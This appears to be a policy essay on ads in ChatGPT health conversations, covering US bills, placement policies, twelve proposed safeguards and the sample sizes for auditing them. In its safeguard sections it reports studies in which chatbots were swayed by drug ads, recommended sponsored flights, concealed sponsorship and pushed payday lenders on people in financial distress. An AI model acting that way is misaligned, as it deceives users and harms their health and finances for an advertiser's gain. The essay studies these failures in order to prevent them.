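The law bars a company from using someone's words to decide *whether* to show an ad, so, read literally, it may also unintentionally bar the company from using them to withhold one. If someone wrote that they felt suicidal, the company couldn't respond by removing the ads. A court probably wouldn't punish a company for removing them, but legislators who copy the law should add an exception.

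### Bills that would go further

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Most deal with other matters, such as children's safety and telling people they are talking to a machine. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) reports that some bills would prohibit companies from selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising. Utah's HB 438 (2026) also dealt with ads within chats, but the tracker lists it as inactive.

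The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Representative Foushee introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 9 July as H.R. 9619, is the most far-reaching proposal on advertising. It resembles Utah's law but covers general assistants and every subject. It would bar companies from using a chat log, including the assistant's answers, to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present it. The bill has no exception for users who consent. People could sue for their actual losses or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

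This would end contextual advertising in ChatGPT as it works now. It would also stop Monday's chat from being used to show the man an ad for reflux capsules, as might happen when he asks for a recipe on Tuesday. But it wouldn't make medical conversations free of ads. OpenAI could still show an ad chosen by location, and the man might see one for a supplement by chance. The bill also repeats the wording problem in Utah's law. Read literally, it would forbid OpenAI to use a conversation's content to keep ads out of that conversation, which is how the current placement rules work.

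Other federal bills would change less. In June, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon proposed extending a bill that would ban selling health and location data to cover what people tell AI services, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). That ban wouldn't stop OpenAI from choosing ads itself. The Youth AI Privacy Act had passed a Senate committee when Gluck and Fryc updated their tracker. It would limit advertising to minors, according to Congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, but OpenAI already keeps ads off accounts it identifies as belonging to minors.

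The federal government may also oppose state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and in February the White House wrote to Utah legislators to oppose a different AI bill, as JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* describes.

### Three policies for one patient

A company could keep ads out of every conversation about health, keep them out only when people discuss their own health or a relative's, or allow ads in every conversation but approve each advertiser individually. OpenAI's current rules combine parts of the second and third policies.

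| What the man asks | All health excluded | Personal health excluded | Case-by-case approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which antacid is cheaper? | No ad | Ad possible | Approved ad possible |
| What can I do about weeks of heartburn? | No ad | No ad | Approved ad possible |
| Why does food stick when I swallow? | No ad | No ad | Approved ad possible |
| How do I make this pasta, a day later? | Ad possible | Ad possible | Approved ad possible |

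Only under case-by-case approval could the man see a hospital ad when he most needs a hospital, but not an ad from the supplement seller. But reviewers approve an advertiser before they know who will see the ad, so they might reasonably accept a reflux-awareness campaign that then reaches someone who may have cancer. To prevent this, they would have to judge each ad against each symptom. With 500 ads and 200 common symptoms, they would have 100,000 pairs to review, not counting symptoms that matter only in combination, such as heartburn with trouble swallowing.

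Suppose a man asks about antacids, then mentions that he gets through a packet a week. Banning ads only from conversations about personal health would protect him from his second question onwards, provided that the company counts symptoms as well as diagnosed illnesses. But he might still see an ad after the first question. Banning ads from all health conversations would close that gap. It would also be easier to apply, because software would have to recognise only the subject and not whose illness it is. Students and bargain hunters would see no ads either, but they would lose little.

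A company setting its own policy should therefore probably keep ads out of all health conversations, since by the earlier estimate this would cost it only 25 to 63 cents per user each year. A legislature has more reason to limit its rule to conversations about personal health, because a court is more likely to uphold a narrow rule. Under either policy, a user who describes symptoms on Monday could still see ads based on them when he asks about pasta on Tuesday. To prevent this, the company would also have to stop using symptoms from earlier conversations to choose ads.

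## Safeguards for the assistant and the advertising system

A company that bans ads from health conversations still needs other rules, because its software will miss some of those conversations and promotional content can appear in an answer even when nobody has bought an ad. The twelve rules proposed here deal first with the assistant and then with the system that sells the ads. OpenAI already follows a few of them, at least in part, and several come from researchers.

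### Keep ads out of the model's input

A model shouldn't receive advertising text when it gives medical advice. The Mount Sinai team recommended this after *Ad-verse Effects* showed that drug ads could change models' choices. According to Shryock, the team wants developers to keep promotional material separate from clinical advice, disclose when a model has received an ad, and test models with and without ads.

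OpenAI keeps ads out of the model's input by default, but when a user asks about an ad through "Ask ChatGPT", the ad stays in the conversation even after the user moves on to a medical question. OpenAI could remove the ad's text once the user stops asking about it, and keep that exchange out of the history that later chats draw on. An auditor with access to the logs could check this by putting a nonsense phrase in a test ad and searching the model's later inputs for it.

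The drawback is that the assistant would sometimes be unable to work out what a follow-up question refers to. If the man with heartburn asks about a supplement, then about his swallowing, and then "is that one cheaper?", the assistant may no longer be able to identify the product, and he'll have to share the ad again.

A more serious objection is that a model can't warn people about an ad it can't see. OpenAI could show the model every ad and instruct it not to be swayed, but instructions may not be enough. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, describes another Mount Sinai-led experiment, in which brief reminders led 19 of 20 models to make fewer potentially harmful choices. The overall rate fell only from 16.6% to 10.1%. Those models were responding to clinical instructions, not ads, but keeping ads out of the model's view still looks safer.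 The assistant doesn't need to know which product is on the man's screen to tell him that no product replaces an examination.

### Write no promotion into a medical answer

Nobody should be able to buy a place in a medical answer, because readers often follow promotion there without recognizing it. OpenAI and Anthropic already promise not to sell such places, but Meta has made no comparable promise.

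Outsiders can look for overlap between ads and answers. In SE Ranking's audit, Deda found the advertiser's name in only 4.44% of answers and its website among the cited sources in 3.63% of ad placements. These results are consistent with OpenAI's promise, but they can't rule out payments by companies that didn't buy an ad placement. Wu and Bao propose a stronger check: the system would record which source contributed to each part of an answer, so an auditor could search for sponsored text directly.

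The rule should also cover promotion that nobody paid the AI company for. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers asked common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, which all have links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers.

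An assistant shouldn't rely on a seller's page for the claim that a treatment works, although that page may be the best source for the treatment's price. Crossman and colleagues want platforms to attribute sources and offer fact-checking tools, which would help readers notice when evidence comes from the seller.

A company that follows this rule gives up the income from selling places in answers. The main objection is that promotion and information overlap, because a patient who needs a clinic has to learn the name of one. The assistant should be free to name a clinic when the patient needs one, as long as it can give a reason that matters to the patient, such as distance, cost or waiting time.

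### Put alarm symptoms first

If someone describes an alarm symptom, the assistant should first tell them what kind of care they need and how soon. Products can come later, if at all. Otherwise, the person might try a remedy while a serious disease goes undiagnosed.

The assistant also has to ask about alarm symptoms that the person hasn't mentioned. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* showed that chatbots don't always do this for heartburn. If someone has had heartburn for weeks, the assistant should ask early on about symptoms such as food sticking, unintended weight loss, vomiting blood and black stools.

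Doctors could test this with scripted conversations. If they ran 300 different scripts and the assistant put care first in every one, they could be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time on conversations of that kind:

3 / 300 = 1%

OpenAI's advertising policies contain no such rule because they govern ads, not medical answers. The rule would cause some unnecessary appointments and worry. People may also stop reading warnings if every answer starts with one, which is a good reason to reserve them for real alarm symptoms. For example, a man with two days of mild heartburn after a large meal doesn't need a cancer warning at the start of the answer.

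### Give a full answer about an ad

When a user asks about an advertised product, the assistant should say that the seller paid for the ad and then cover the product's benefits, risks and alternatives, including generic or cheaper ones. The fair balance requirement for drug ads doesn't apply to the assistant's reply, so without this safeguard the user may hear only the benefits. OpenAI promises that advertisers won't influence such replies, but not that the replies will mention risks or prices.

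Showing users a neutral comparison may help more than warning them. *Just Ask for a Table* tested ten open models with instructions that mentioned an airline sponsorship. The models recommended the sponsored, more expensive flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For two OpenAI models, the same request reduced the rate from 53.0% to zero. An assistant could provide the comparison without being asked.

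The comparison has to include seeing a doctor and buying nothing, because a person with an alarm symptom may need none of the products in the table, whereas every passenger needs a flight. In the same study, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to people in financial distress in all 200 trials, and even a clear comparison of those lenders would have been bad advice.

The assistant also has to consider products other than well-known brands. Daiju Ueda, senior author of the *Nature Health* study of brand preferences, told Wanjek that healthcare AI needs to be evaluated for bias in product selection and for how it handles cost. A tester could mark each reply against a checklist and compare any prices it gives with an independent list.

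Advertisers may object to paying for a card that leads to a list of cheaper rivals, and a long answer could bury the important part. But the answer can be short. If the man asks about some herbal capsules, the assistant might reply:

"A doctor should check why food is sticking before you try anything. The seller paid for this ad. I found no good evidence that these capsules treat reflux, and they may interact with other medicines. A generic antacid costs less, but you would still need to find out why you have trouble swallowing."

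### Ask only questions that could change the advice

An assistant could ask questions that mainly help the ad system because they reveal someone's budget or favourite brands or prolong the conversation. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent, but it has no specific rule about questions.

Counting an assistant's clarifying questions wouldn't show why it asked them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT asked a clarifying question in 82% of its answers that recommended products, compared with 94% for Gemini and 97% for Google's AI Overviews. Many of those questions were probably useful.

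In a medical conversation, the assistant should ask a question only if some plausible answer would change its advice. Testers can check this by copying the conversation, giving a different answer in each copy, and comparing what the assistant recommends. Different answers to "Does food ever stick when you swallow?" should lead to very different advice, while answers to "Do you prefer capsules or gummies?" usually won't.

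The rule would make the assistant somewhat less friendly, since doctors sometimes ask questions just to put a patient at ease. It could also miss questions that serve both medical and advertising purposes. Asking what the man can afford helps the assistant suggest a cheaper medicine, but his answer also reveals his budget to the ad system. For questions like that, the company would have to show an auditor that it doesn't reward the model for advertising revenue.

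### Tell users about the ads truthfully

If a user asks whether a conversation contains ads, the assistant should answer correctly and explain how the system chose them. Keeping ads out of the model's input makes this harder, because a model that doesn't receive the ads may tell the user there are none.

The ad system could solve this by passing the model a short status note when the user asks. The note would show whether an ad is on the screen and whether the system used the current chat, past chats or location to choose it. It wouldn't include the advertiser's name or any of the ad's text.

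OpenAI already gives users some information about ad targeting outside the chat. An ad's menu has an "About this ad" option that explains why the user is seeing it, and the settings list the topics the system uses. An auditor could test the assistant's own answers by asking the same question in 100 chats with an ad and 100 without, then comparing the replies with the ad system's records.

The burden of this rule is small, but its benefit may be small too. Labels did little to change people's choices in most of the experiments, and a truthful explanation may do no better. The rule is justified because people shouldn't get a false answer to a direct question, even if the truth doesn't change what they buy.

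### Judge the whole conversation

The ad system should recheck the whole conversation after every message. If a user describes a symptom, whether their own or a relative's, the system should stop showing ads in that conversation and remove any it has already shown. Otherwise, a user advised to see a doctor could scroll up and find a supplement ad beneath the first answer.

OpenAI's current rules can allow ads in a conversation after a passing reference to a sensitive subject. The proposed rule would bar ads from the conversation after even a passing mention of a symptom.

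Testers can check this with pairs of conversations that differ only in one sentence about a symptom. They should place the sentence in the first message of some pairs and the fifth message of others, and include symptoms described in everyday words, such as bread "getting stuck".

The rule would stop ads in some conversations for little reason. A runner who mentions a sore knee while choosing shoes would see no more ads, although an ad for socks would do no harm. OpenAI could stop ads only when a user mentions alarm symptoms, but its software would then have to make a medical judgement that also depends on combinations of symptoms.

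Users who want to go back to a card that has disappeared could still find the ad in the history OpenAI keeps in its ad settings.

### When unsure, show no ad

Software that classifies conversations usually gives a probability, so someone has to decide how sure it must be before it shows an ad. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is medical, *V* the value of an ad in an ordinary conversation, and *H* the harm of an ad in a medical one. Showing the ad is worthwhile only if:

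*p* < *V* / (*V* + *H*)

If showing an ad in a medical conversation does 50 times as much harm as showing it in a non-medical one does good, the system should withhold the ad whenever the estimated probability that the conversation is medical exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The ratio is a moral and commercial judgement, and the company should publish the one it uses.

*AdsWorldEngine* (2026) suggests that a system for deciding whether an ad fits a conversation can reject more irrelevant ads while losing few relevant ones. Initial training on human-labelled examples made the system accept more irrelevant ads, so it was then trained to make fewer of these mistakes. Compared with prompting GPT-5, the final version's rate of accepting irrelevant ads was 12.71% lower, while its rate of accepting relevant ones was only 0.78% lower. But a half-described symptom is harder to recognise than an irrelevant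 ad, so similar caution in medical conversations could lead a system to reject more suitable ads.

Under OpenAI's ad policies, an ad or landing page can't run if the company's systems can't review it. OpenAI has published no equivalent rule for conversations that its systems can't classify. Advertisers would correctly object that such a rule would block harmless ads, but the people in those conversations would lose very little.

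### Don't choose ads from health facts in other chats

The system shouldn't use a symptom from one conversation to choose an ad in another. The simplest way to prevent this is to filter out health information before it reaches the store of topics and memories that the ad system can read.

Meta promises not to use health topics from its AI chats to target ads, but OpenAI clearly promises this only for connected medical records. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how Meta will separate out health topics. Its participants worried that companies would use their questions about sexual and reproductive health to target ads. Wu and Bao would let each user decide whether a company may use personal data to choose ads. This would protect health information less than excluding it from ad targeting, because many people never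 change their settings.

Ads can be chosen without using past chats. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes ads based on the user's current question, rough location and device. Users had a choice before any personalisation began.

An auditor could test the rule with two groups of accounts. On Monday, the auditor would mention reflux using only the first group, and on Tuesday would ask for a pasta recipe using both. Suppose 1% of the ads shown to the second group are for digestive products, and using Monday's chat would raise this share to 3% in the first group. By the formula used earlier for comparing two groups of answers, the auditor would need about 760 accounts in each group that were shown an ad.

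Ads would be less relevant if the company didn't use chats to target them, and some users would regret that. A person with coeliac disease, for example, might be glad to see ads for gluten-free pasta. The company could let people choose such topics in their settings instead of inferring them from their chats.

### Limit what a click reveals

An advertiser that runs separate campaigns for different health conditions can tell which campaign brought a visitor, because OpenAI lets it add tracking tags that stay in place when someone clicks an ad.

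For health ads, OpenAI should allow each advertiser only one tag and one landing page. The advertiser would know that a visitor came from ChatGPT but not from which campaign. OpenAI could still report each campaign's total sales, as long as it withheld totals small enough to identify someone. A tester would click on the same company's ads in conversations about different conditions and check that the web addresses matched.

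Advertisers would find it harder to see which ads work and to tailor a page to the visitor. Many people could be affected. SE Ranking's own ChatGPT campaigns had a click rate of 1.30%, according to Deda, and at that rate a million views would produce 13,000 visits.

The objection is that the rule does nothing when the type of business reveals the condition. A clinic that treats only swallowing disorders will guess why someone has come, whatever the link contains. OpenAI's terms already forbid such guesses, but OpenAI can't see whether advertisers obey, so it's better to keep information about the person's condition out of the link.

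### Name the company behind a help-seeking ad

A disease-awareness card should name the company that paid for it and state whether that company sells a treatment for the disease. Otherwise, a drug company might run a campaign under a name that sounds like a charity's, and the reader wouldn't know that the company profits if more people seek treatment.

OpenAI's ad cards show the advertiser's name, and its policies require advertisers to be truthful about their ownership and affiliations. Companies that refer customers to other businesses must also disclose that role prominently. A similar requirement for disease campaigns would need only a short line, such as "Paid for by Acme, which sells reflux medicine" (45 characters). OpenAI could check the disclosure against public lists of approved drugs when it reviews the campaign.

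If Acme sells only one reflux medicine, the line stating its interest might point to that drug, and the FDA could then treat the card as a product-claim ad. The agency would need to say that a plain statement of the sponsor's interest doesn't make a card a product-claim ad. Companies also fund patient groups, so the rule should cover any drug company that pays for most of a campaign, even if a charity's name is on the card.

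### Let outsiders measure the errors

OpenAI should let independent auditors test where ads appear and publish how often its system makes mistakes. In January, the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) criticised the company for not explaining what counts as "sensitive", how broadly it would define "health", or who decides. OpenAI has since published examples and explained how it assesses context, but it still has not published error rates.

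A useful report would include the definition of a medical conversation, the share of medical conversations that the system leaves open to ads, and the share of harmless conversations that it closes to them. It should give separate figures for conversations with alarm symptoms, because a low average error rate could hide many errors in that group.

Outside researchers can audit the advertising system. In August, Emma Lurie and three colleagues published an audit that used 91 simulated accounts, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. If that pattern holds for real users, poorer people will also see more of the ads that appear by mistake.

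Testing placement from outside takes many conversations, because the absence of an ad doesn't prove that the system closed the conversation. There may have been no suitable advertiser. Suppose an auditor wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of conversations with an alarm symptom carry an ad when one is available. They need about 3,000 such conversations, with no ads in any of them. If ads are available in 28.69% of the conversations, as in SE Ranking's healthcare sample, the auditor has to run about 10,500:

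3,000 / 0.2869 ≈ 10,500

OpenAI could make this much cheaper by providing test accounts in which an ad always appears unless a placement rule blocks it.

Auditors could test how the system ranks ads in a similar way, by changing one thing at a time. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) used 2,000 matched pairs of shopping queries and ads to check whether details such as the advertiser's identity affected a model's judgement of relevance. *CHO-Bench* (2026) made over 1.19 million comparisons of an ad's rank with and without context hints, keeping the query and the competing ads the same. Its developers used their own ranking models, so the results can't show how OpenAI ranks ads. But an auditor with access could use the same method to see whether a hint like "heartburn after meals" moves a supplement ad above a hospital ad.

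OpenAI can publish an audit's error rates but keep the test conversations private, since sellers could use such details to evade its filters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that in the European Union, OpenAI must already undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data because ChatGPT is designated as a very large search engine. But OpenAI sells health ads mainly in the United States, which has no equivalent law.

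### A paired test for the assistant

The Mount Sinai team recommended testing models with and without promotional content, but a company also needs to know how many cases to use and what counts as passing. The following design tests what happens when an ad reaches the model, as it can through "Ask ChatGPT".

Doctors write 500 cases, each with at least four acceptable options. The cases should involve the products the assistant carries ads for, such as hospitals, home tests and supplements. The tester runs each case 20 times without an ad and 20 times after an ad for one of the options, using a new conversation each time. That makes 20,000 answers for each model. For each case, the tester calculates how much more often the model recommends the advertised option after the ad than without it, then averages the differences across all cases.

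The number of cases matters more than the number of answers. If the model recommends the advertised option 35% of the time without an ad, chance alone will make the results for a single case vary by about 15 percentage points (one standard deviation). Suppose the true effect of an ad also varies by 10 points from case to case. The combined variation is:

√(15² + 10²) ≈ 18 points

Suppose the largest acceptable average increase is 2 points. The number of cases required is then:

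*n* ≈ 6.18 × (18 / 2)² ≈ 500

The factor of 6.18 gives a model that ads don't affect an 80% chance of passing, and a model with a true increase of 2 points only a 5% chance. To pass, a model must have an observed average increase of no more than about 0.7 points:

2 − 1.645 × 18 / √500 ≈ 0.7

One in five unaffected models would fail by chance. With 1,000 cases, the pass mark rises to about 1.1 points and only about 3% of unaffected models fail. The company should choose the number of cases in advance, because a pass obtained by repeating the test until the model succeeds is weak evidence that the model is unaffected.

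The average can hide a few complete reversals like those in the Mount Sinai study. If the advertised option gains 50 points or more in any case, the tester should rerun that case with fresh conversations, and the model should fail if the jump happens again. The model should also fail if an ad makes it less likely to send people with alarm symptoms to a doctor.

The Mount Sinai study used 33 cases, enough to find an average increase of 12.6 points. On the assumptions above, 33 cases would leave a margin of error of almost 3 points however often the researchers repeated them, so they couldn't rule out an increase of 2 points in any one model. Jeannot reports no clear effect on three Claude models, but researchers would need a larger test to establish whether those models pass.

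In an earlier audit, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT and to the version OpenAI sells to software developers. The websites shown as sources overlapped by only 12% on average, so testers should use the consumer product.

Testers should also check their scoring by hand. *Just Ask for a Table* used another model to classify answers, and a setting that cut the classifier's replies short made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. Another mistake made models appear to conceal sponsorship 3% of the time, when the original study had found about 96%. Either mistake could lead testers to pass a model that performs badly.

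The main expense is the doctors' time. If each case takes an hour to write and check, 500 cases take one doctor about three months. The 2-point limit is debatable, since a 1-point limit would be safer but would require about 2,000 cases.

### The heartburn conversation under these rules

In his first message, the man says he has had heartburn for several weeks. Because this is a symptom, no ad appears. The assistant asks whether food sticks when he swallows, because the answer would change its advice. He says bread and meat do. In the original conversation, he didn't mention this until his third message.

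The assistant now tells him to see a doctor soon and explains that the cause could be a narrowed gullet or, less often, something more serious. It doesn't ask which remedies he likes. If he wants to know where to go, it compares local clinics, including any that advertise with OpenAI, by waiting time and cost.

If the software misses his first message and shows a supplement card, the card disappears when he mentions his swallowing. If he has already used "Ask ChatGPT" to ask about the supplement, he learns that the seller paid for the ad, that a generic antacid is cheaper, and that neither replaces an examination. The ad's text is then removed from the conversation before he asks about clinics.

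If he clicks on the card before it disappears, the seller learns that he came from ChatGPT but not that he was asking about heartburn, though it can guess from what he buys. When he asks for a pasta recipe on Tuesday, he may see an ad for cookware, but the system doesn't use his reflux to choose it.

The rules also have a downside for him, because he'll never see a hospital's card that might have led him to a quick appointment. The assistant can make up for this only if it has accurate information about local clinics.

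### Ranking the rules by evidence

The table ranks the rules by how well evidence supports them, from strongest to weakest.

| Rule | Best evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep ads out of the model's input | Drug ads changed recommendations in a controlled test of 12 models | Effects on patients |
| Write no promotion into answers | A persuasive chatbot more than doubled choices of sponsored books | An equally clear effect for health products |
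| Give a full answer about an ad | Neutral comparisons nearly ended recommendations of sponsored flights | A test with medical products |
| Put alarm symptoms first | Ordinary medical practice, and chatbots' misplaced reassurance about heartburn | Proof that the order of an answer changes what people do |
| Don't use health facts from other chats | OpenAI says past chats can affect ads | How often symptoms do |
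| Limit what a click reveals | Tracking tags persist on clicks | A known case involving chat ads |
| When unsure, show no ad | One ad system became more selective at little cost | A test on medical conversations |
| Judge the whole conversation | Patients often leave out or delay important details | A measured effect on care |
| Let outsiders measure errors | Researchers have audited ChatGPT's ads | Proof that publishing errors reduces them |
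| Tell users about ads truthfully | Mixed results from labels | Proof that it protects people |
| Name the company behind a help-seeking ad | No direct test | Any measured effect |
| Ask only questions that could change the advice | No direct test | Evidence that companies ask the other kind |

Only the rules on the model's input and on promotion in answers have strong experimental support, though the experiments tested models and book buyers. The comparison rule is supported by good results from another field. The two privacy rules are based on known features of OpenAI's system and on a judgement that people shouldn't have to reveal an illness to an advertiser. The last three rules are based almost entirely on judgement. So is the strictness of the placement rules, because nobody has measured how often an ad delays care.

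OpenAI already does most of what the two best-supported rules require. Its biggest gaps are in ad placement and the use of past chats, where the evidence is thinner. OpenAI has the data to produce better evidence, which it could reasonably ask for before accepting an expensive rule. In the meantime, withholding ads from people who describe symptoms would cost it little.
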